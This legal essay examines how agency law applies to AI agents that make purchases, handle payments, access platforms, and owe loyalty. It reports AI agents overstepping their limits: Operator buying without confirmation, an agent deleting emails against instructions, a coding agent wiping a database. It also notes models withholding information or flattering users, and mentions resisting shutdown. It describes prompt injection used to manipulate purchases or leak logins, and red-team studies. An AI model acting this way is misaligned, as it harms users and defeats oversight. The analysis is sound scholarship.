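| Facts | Instrument view, with ordinary contract law | Legal agency | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller knew of the cap | The firm can probably escape | The firm can escape | The firm can escape if it could not reasonably have expected the purchase |
| The seller knew of the cap, but the firm knowingly kept the van | The firm probably pays | The firm pays | The firm probably pays |
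| The seller planted a hidden instruction | The firm can escape | The firm can escape | The firm can probably escape |
| A stranger planted it, and the seller was innocent | The firm probably pays | The firm probably pays | The firm pays |

A seller who knows about the cap cannot rely on apparent authority, just as with the human buyer. On the instrument view, the seller's knowledge should also support a defense based on mistake or the objective theory of contract. A strict tool theory without those defenses would still bind the firm. Article 8 may not protect the firm if the AI agent had already ignored the cap twice that month, because the seller could argue that the firm should have expected a third time. The firm would then need the law of mistake, which article 8 preserves.

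If the firm learns all this and still keeps the van, it ratifies the purchase under agency law and owes the full $23,000. Under the instrument view, there is no unauthorized act to ratify, but a court could treat keeping the van as the firm's own acceptance of the price. The seller would then not need to rely on what the AI agent did, and article 8 would not help the firm.

The last two rows concern prompt injection, in which someone hides text on a web page or in a document to make an AI system follow their instructions instead of the user's. A seller who does this to raise the price has committed fraud and should not be able to enforce the deal. The case is harder when a stranger hid the text and both the firm and the seller are innocent. The firm could argue that the purchase was the stranger's act, much like a forged order. The comments to UETA mention evidence of forgery and the claim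 that "a hacker intervened" as relevant to attribution. But the firm's own system placed the order. A human buyer deceived by a stranger would still bind the firm, and the firm is better placed than the seller to protect its AI agent from manipulation.

### Unwanted payments

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees and tip. Fowler had not told it to buy anything, and OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before a purchase.

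A consumer may not be able to have the bank reverse such a payment as unauthorized, because payment law defines that word narrowly. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, which cover debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login details, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when the person exceeds the authority given, so a consumer who lends a friend a debit card for a $20 purchase bears the loss if the friend spends $200.

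These rules refer to persons and do not fit AI agents neatly. On the instrument view, the consumer made the transfer, so it does not count as unauthorized. If a bank compared the AI agent to a friend the consumer had given the card to, the exclusion for shared credentials would apply. The consumer probably loses either way, and a consumer who eats the eggs has also benefited from the transfer. The case for protection is stronger if a hidden instruction makes the AI agent reveal the login details and a thief then uses them, because the consumer never gave the thief access.

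Federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, so whether the limit applies depends on agency law. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit did not apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily handed over the card. A court that accepted the comparison would probably treat a user who gave an AI agent a card and a private spending cap the same way. Users may still have other grounds for disputing a charge, such as goods that never arrived.

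### When a platform refuses the user's agent

A user can authorize an AI agent to shop, but the store may not want to deal with it. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a tool that buys items on Amazon for users, and won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site through the AI agent. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

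The Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) notes that the ruling did not end the underlying lawsuit.

For now, the user's permission is enough to keep the tool on Amazon despite the company's refusal. But the court was judging, early in the case, whether Amazon was likely to win under hacking laws, so the ruling does not establish that users have a general right to send AI agents wherever they have accounts. A platform might still enforce its terms of service against the user, for example by closing the account. The court's reasoning also resembles the instrument view, which here protects the company that supplies the tool.

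The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, would create a clearer right. It would let users delegate their access to "custodial user agents", which covered platforms would have to admit on the same terms as the user. The June draft defined such an agent as software "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform (DLA Piper, 2026). That draft would also require the AI agent to make clear to outside websites that it is validly authorized (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee in July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

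Providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop technical standards for limiting, verifying and revoking a user's consent. Platforms could revoke access in appropriate cases but would have to report denials to the Commission. AI agents would access platforms through a separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, so it may not cover Comet's shopping tool.

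Authorization under the bill would determine whether the AI agent may enter a platform, but not what it may commit the user to. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that costs far more than expected. The bill has no rule on whether that booking binds the user, or on how the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider should share the loss.

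## Agency duties as a model for designing and regulating AI agents

A human travel agent asked for "a good hotel in New York" would have to read the request reasonably, put the client's interests first and perhaps ask about the budget. Developers could build AI agents to behave the same way, and lawmakers could require it, whether or not the law counts them as agents. The fullest statement of this third view of agency law and AI is Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, posted in 2024, revised in 2025 and published in the Notre Dame Law Review in 2026. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and does not claim that it applies to AI agents directly.

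Kolt combines agency law with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which studies the losses that arise when people delegate work to someone with different goals and better information. Both are relevant to the alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. An AI system pursues the goal its user sets and may sacrifice things the user forgot to mention. For example, a system told to increase a shop's profit, which is easy to measure, may become less honest with customers, which is harder to measure.

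DeMott's warning against borrowing selected parts of agency law still applies here, but an imperfect analogy does less damage when engineers use it to find design problems than when a court uses it to decide who is liable.

### One instruction, four problems

Kolt's main example is a user who asks an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, a task that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed as a test for AI.

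Users know less about an AI agent's abilities and conduct than a principal would want to know. For example, a user can't easily tell beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop. Afterward, the user can see the profit but may not learn whether the system misled customers to earn it. A human agent would have to disclose such facts. Kolt thinks it reasonable to expect the same of AI agents, but researchers cannot yet reliably determine what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. Models can also withhold information strategically or tell users what they want to hear.

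The AI agent's authority is also vague, because the user has not specified which platform to use, what to sell or how to advertise. A human agent would have to infer what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. But questions take up the user's time, and delegating the shop achieves little if the user must approve every sale. A sensible shopkeeper might ask before spending half the money on one product, but not before ordering packing tape. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, call for research on when an AI agent should clarify a request at the outset and when it should seek confirmation before acting.

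An AI agent can be disloyal even if it has no interests of its own, because the company behind it might, for example, use the shop's confidential sales data for marketing or to train new models. Kolt discusses possible safeguards, including a duty to disclose conflicts of interest and a presumption of disloyalty, which the AI agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions help the user. Kolt concedes that translating loyalty into software is, on some level, the alignment problem. Engineers therefore still have to work out how to reach the goal that agency law describes.

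The AI agent may also delegate parts of the job by creating other AI agents or hiring people online. Kolt notes that researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to recruit a crowd worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Agency law's limits on appointing subagents, which are looser in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached, could also apply to AI agents. These limits leave open whether a secondary AI agent must report to the user or only to the system that created it. A user who wants to stop the shop may also have to stop every AI agent involved.

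### Why rewards, monitoring and penalties may fail

A shop owner could motivate a human manager with a share of the profits because the manager wants money, but an AI agent by default does not. Developers might be able to build in that desire, but the AI agent would then have a reason to put its own interests ahead of the user's, a conflict that agency law exists largely to control.

Kolt adds that rewards address disloyalty, as when an executive knows what the shareholders want but does something else, whereas AI agents often fail because they are not competent to do the job, especially if the task is unlike anything in their training data. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, got the airline's refund rules wrong, and a reward would not have taught it the right ones.

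Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this only in part. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small office shop, much as in Kolt's example. As Desai and Riedl recount, Claude turned down good offers, was tricked into stocking tungsten cubes in a snack fridge, and sold goods at a loss. Models have since become far more capable, but they still fail at some difficult work. Desai and Riedl cite Anthropic's report that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026.

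Other failures look more like disobedience or disloyalty than incompetence. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta had to stop an AI agent that was deleting her emails against her instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate the user's own computer. The coding agent that wiped PocketOS's database also broke explicit rules. In experiments that put models under extreme conditions with conflicting instructions, the models sometimes followed the company's hidden instructions over the user's. According to Kolt, there is limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests.

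An overeager employee who ignores a rule to finish a task may be neither incapable nor selfish, so classifying failures as problems of either competence or motive is too simple. Agency law treats ignoring the rule as a breach of the duty to obey, which may be a better guide to such failures than the rules on self-dealing.

AI agents are difficult to monitor because they work so fast, as in the PocketOS deletion, and on such a large scale. People may also struggle to judge a system built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and users may come to trust them too much.

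In some respects, though, AI agents are easier to observe than people. They can log everything they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with employees. Desai and Riedl accuse Kolt of inconsistency for endorsing such tools while doubting that monitoring will work. But the two positions are compatible, because recording everything an AI agent does is easier than understanding the record in time to intervene.

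Penalties work least well on software. A user can dismiss an AI agent by switching it off, unless the business depends on it or the system resists shutdown, but fines, prison and disgrace do not deter it. These penalties can still deter the companies that build and deploy the agent, and much of Kolt's proposal concerns those companies.

### Visibility and liability

Kolt proposes three principles for governing AI agents: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility means being able to tell when an AI agent is involved and what it is doing. Kolt points to proposals for identifiers, real-time surveillance and activity logs, and for giving outside auditors access to the underlying models' code and training data.

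Kolt would divide liability among developers, deployers and users by considering each one's ability to prevent the harm and resources to remedy it. Relevant facts include who had the results of safety tests and who could change the system's design or operation. Suppose the AI shopkeeper sells phone chargers that catch fire. A developer that had seen the system ignore product recalls during testing could have done much more to prevent this than a user who typed a single sentence.

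Unlike the Restatement's control test for employees, this approach does not reward companies for giving their systems more freedom. But its two parts can point to different companies. For example, a small developer may have known about the fault but have no money, while a wealthy deployer can pay but cannot inspect the model. Kolt does not say which part should count for more in such cases.

Principals are liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests that a similar rule could cover companies that design or deploy AI agents. But Kolt doubts that liability should be limited to foreseeable harm, because AI agents are so unpredictable.

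The duty of care is harder to adapt. The standard is higher for agents with special skills, so an AI agent built for tax work would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same task. That seems fair, but Kolt warns that large developers might respond by avoiding specialist products, leaving them to companies with less money to spend on safety.

### Limits built into software

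Desai and Riedl think Kolt's principles are too vague for engineers to implement. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for software that avoids them. Human agents avoid misconduct partly because they fear the consequences, but software can sometimes make misconduct impossible.

Programs usually communicate through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which accept only requests in a fixed format. To buy a book this way, an AI agent must send the store the product details, the user's credentials and a card number. The store's system then requests approval from the card company, and either company can refuse the purchase.

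In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a historian asks an AI agent to acquire anything on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book whose price two sellers' pricing programs have raised to $24 million, as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit, so the purchase is stopped without anyone having to threaten the AI agent with a lawsuit.

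A $20,000 limit on a firm's payment account would stop its AI agent from paying $23,000 for a van. But the AI agent might still be able to agree to that price, and the firm could then owe more than the account limit allows it to pay. A safer design would block the order itself. The system could also disclose the limit to the seller, which would remove any apparent authority to exceed it, but few buyers want to reveal their maximum price during a negotiation.

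Technical limits also depend on giving an AI agent narrow access. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw can run any command its user could type, which lets it get around some of the barriers they describe. The PocketOS agent likewise needed only a stray access token to get around such limits.

To catch mistakes that AI agents make within their limits, Desai and Riedl suggest that the agents explain their plans before doing anything irreversible. Suppose a user wants an urgent document in another city by nine the next morning. The AI agent could say that it plans to pay $150 for FedEx because the user stressed urgency and set no budget. The user could then choose the US Postal Service for $75. These explanations do not always reflect how the model reached its decision, so they are more useful for catching misunderstandings than for exposing conflicts of interest.

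### Loyalty and the shopping agent

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The AI agent pays $350, although another store sells the same model for $300, because the more expensive store pays the AI agent's developer a commission. The purchase is within the AI agent's authority, but a loyal agent would have saved the user another $50. Desai and Riedl use this example to show that current training leaves out loyalty. The example is realistic. They cite a report that Daydream, an AI shopping service, earns a 20 percent commission.

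Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty, along with disclosure that an AI agent is acting for a user. A human buyer would need the user's informed consent to keep the commission. An AI agent built on this model would have to either ignore commissions when it ranks products or tell the user before buying that the store pays its developer and that the same phonograph costs $50 less elsewhere. A general statement in the terms of service that the company "may receive payments from partners" would not be enough.

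Users often cannot see who has influenced a recommendation. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" for this reason. Cheong and colleagues describe several layers of influence in *Agents Aren't Agents*. One company trains the model, another may host it and add system instructions, and a third may add its own prompts and tools, all before the user types a request.

In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, made explicit that models should follow the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer building on it, then the user's. Desai and Riedl point to an example in which a store's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers the store's own. This is fine when the assistant plainly belongs to the store, but not when users believe it is working for them. OpenAI reorganized the document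 in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, but it still sets firm limits on what users can ask for.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI agents cannot give the undivided loyalty agency law requires, even if the law made them persons. They add that the threat of liability cannot make a model loyal, and that a model loyal only to its user would carry out harmful orders. But not every outside rule divides an agent's loyalty. A lawyer must obey the rules of the court as well as the client, and is not considered disloyal for doing so. The same reasoning applies to a safety rule against helping with fraud. A hidden commission does divide the agent's loyalty, because the developer profits at the user's expense.

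They are more persuasive on who should owe the duty. In their example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. The writer's agency relationship is with LitAI, which should take full responsibility for what its AI agents do. As in the Workday case, the supposed legal agent is the company, not its software. But Cheong and colleagues warn that providers can use their terms of service to cap liability or force disputes into arbitration. Lawmakers who want users to rely on such a duty would have to limit those terms.

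Kolt's principle of inclusivity strains loyalty in a different way, because it calls for AI agents to serve a wider range of interests than their users' own. Kolt argues that an AI agent that pursues only a shop's profits might charge unfair prices or buy from heavily polluting suppliers. Kolt compares the broader role to that of an agent with several principals, or a trustee who must treat beneficiaries impartially. But the public has not appointed the AI agent, and Kolt admits it would be impractical to get consent from everyone with a stake in a popular system.

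Inclusivity conflicts with loyalty when an AI agent gives up something of the user's without asking. In another version of the phonograph example, the AI agent chooses the $350 store because the store has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values developers trained into the system. The user may support the cause too, but did not get to decide whether to spend $50 on it. The conflict mostly disappears if the wider interests are written into laws that bind everyone, such as rules on pollution and discrimination, because loyal human agents already work within those limits.

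### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

A human agent has no duty to obey an order to break the law, and criminal and tort law usually give the agent personal reasons to refuse. An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, so a perfectly loyal one might do whatever its user wanted. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call such systems "AI henchmen". Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, a henchman obeys the law only when breaking it is not worth the risk. If asked to turn $100,000 into $1 million, it would sell counterfeit goods if the profits were high and the risk of detection low.

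O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design them to obey those duties, even when a user orders otherwise. AI agents would be "legal actors", which can have duties without having rights, so they would not need to be legal persons. The case is strongest for AI agents used in government. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and replacing them with AI agents that obey such orders would remove that check on abuse. Immunity rules also make it hard to hold officials and the state liable afterward. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when private AI agents should face the same requirement.

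A duty to obey the law would be difficult for AI agents to follow because the law is often unclear. Earlier proposals relied on programmers to translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already reason about statutes and cases in ordinary language, and that future AI agents could consult lawyers in hard cases. They would also let AI agents take some legal risks and focus on basic rules, such as the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. An AI agent that avoided every doubtful act could not run an ordinary business, while one that accepted too much risk would be little better than an agent willing to break the law for its principal.

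Laws can also be unjust, and people are sometimes right to break them. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask AI agents to obey every law, and their answer to this objection relies partly on the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws. That answer is much weaker under a dictatorship, where law-following AI agents could make repression more efficient. But an AI agent barred from illegal acts does not have to carry out every legal order, and developers could still train it to refuse orders that are lawful but cruel.

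The hardest objection, raised by Cheong and colleagues, is that programming a system to act dutifully does not create a legal duty, and nobody can punish an AI agent for breaking one. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead impose fines and tort liability on the people who develop or use "henchmen", AI agents that would break the law for their principals. They would also require anyone deploying an AI agent in a high-stakes setting to show first that it follows the law.

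Even if people bear all the sanctions, giving AI agents duties of their own may help close the gap that Paul Ohm described in the federal hacking law, which applies only to intentional access. If an AI agent had a duty not to break into other companies' computers, lawmakers could hold its deployer responsible for a break-in that no person intended. They would have to define that duty without relying on human intent, or decide when software counts as acting intentionally.

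Requiring proof before deployment would also depend on good tests, and current AI agents might not pass them. O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading developers already instruct their AI agents to follow the law. But in *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study that Desai and Riedl discuss, participants often got OpenClaw agents to take malicious actions, although this frequently took considerable effort and some attempts failed. Malicious acts are not always illegal, so the study only indirectly tests whether agents follow the law. Desai and Riedl stress that malicious users were behind every case, but those are the users whose orders a law-following AI agent would have to refuse.
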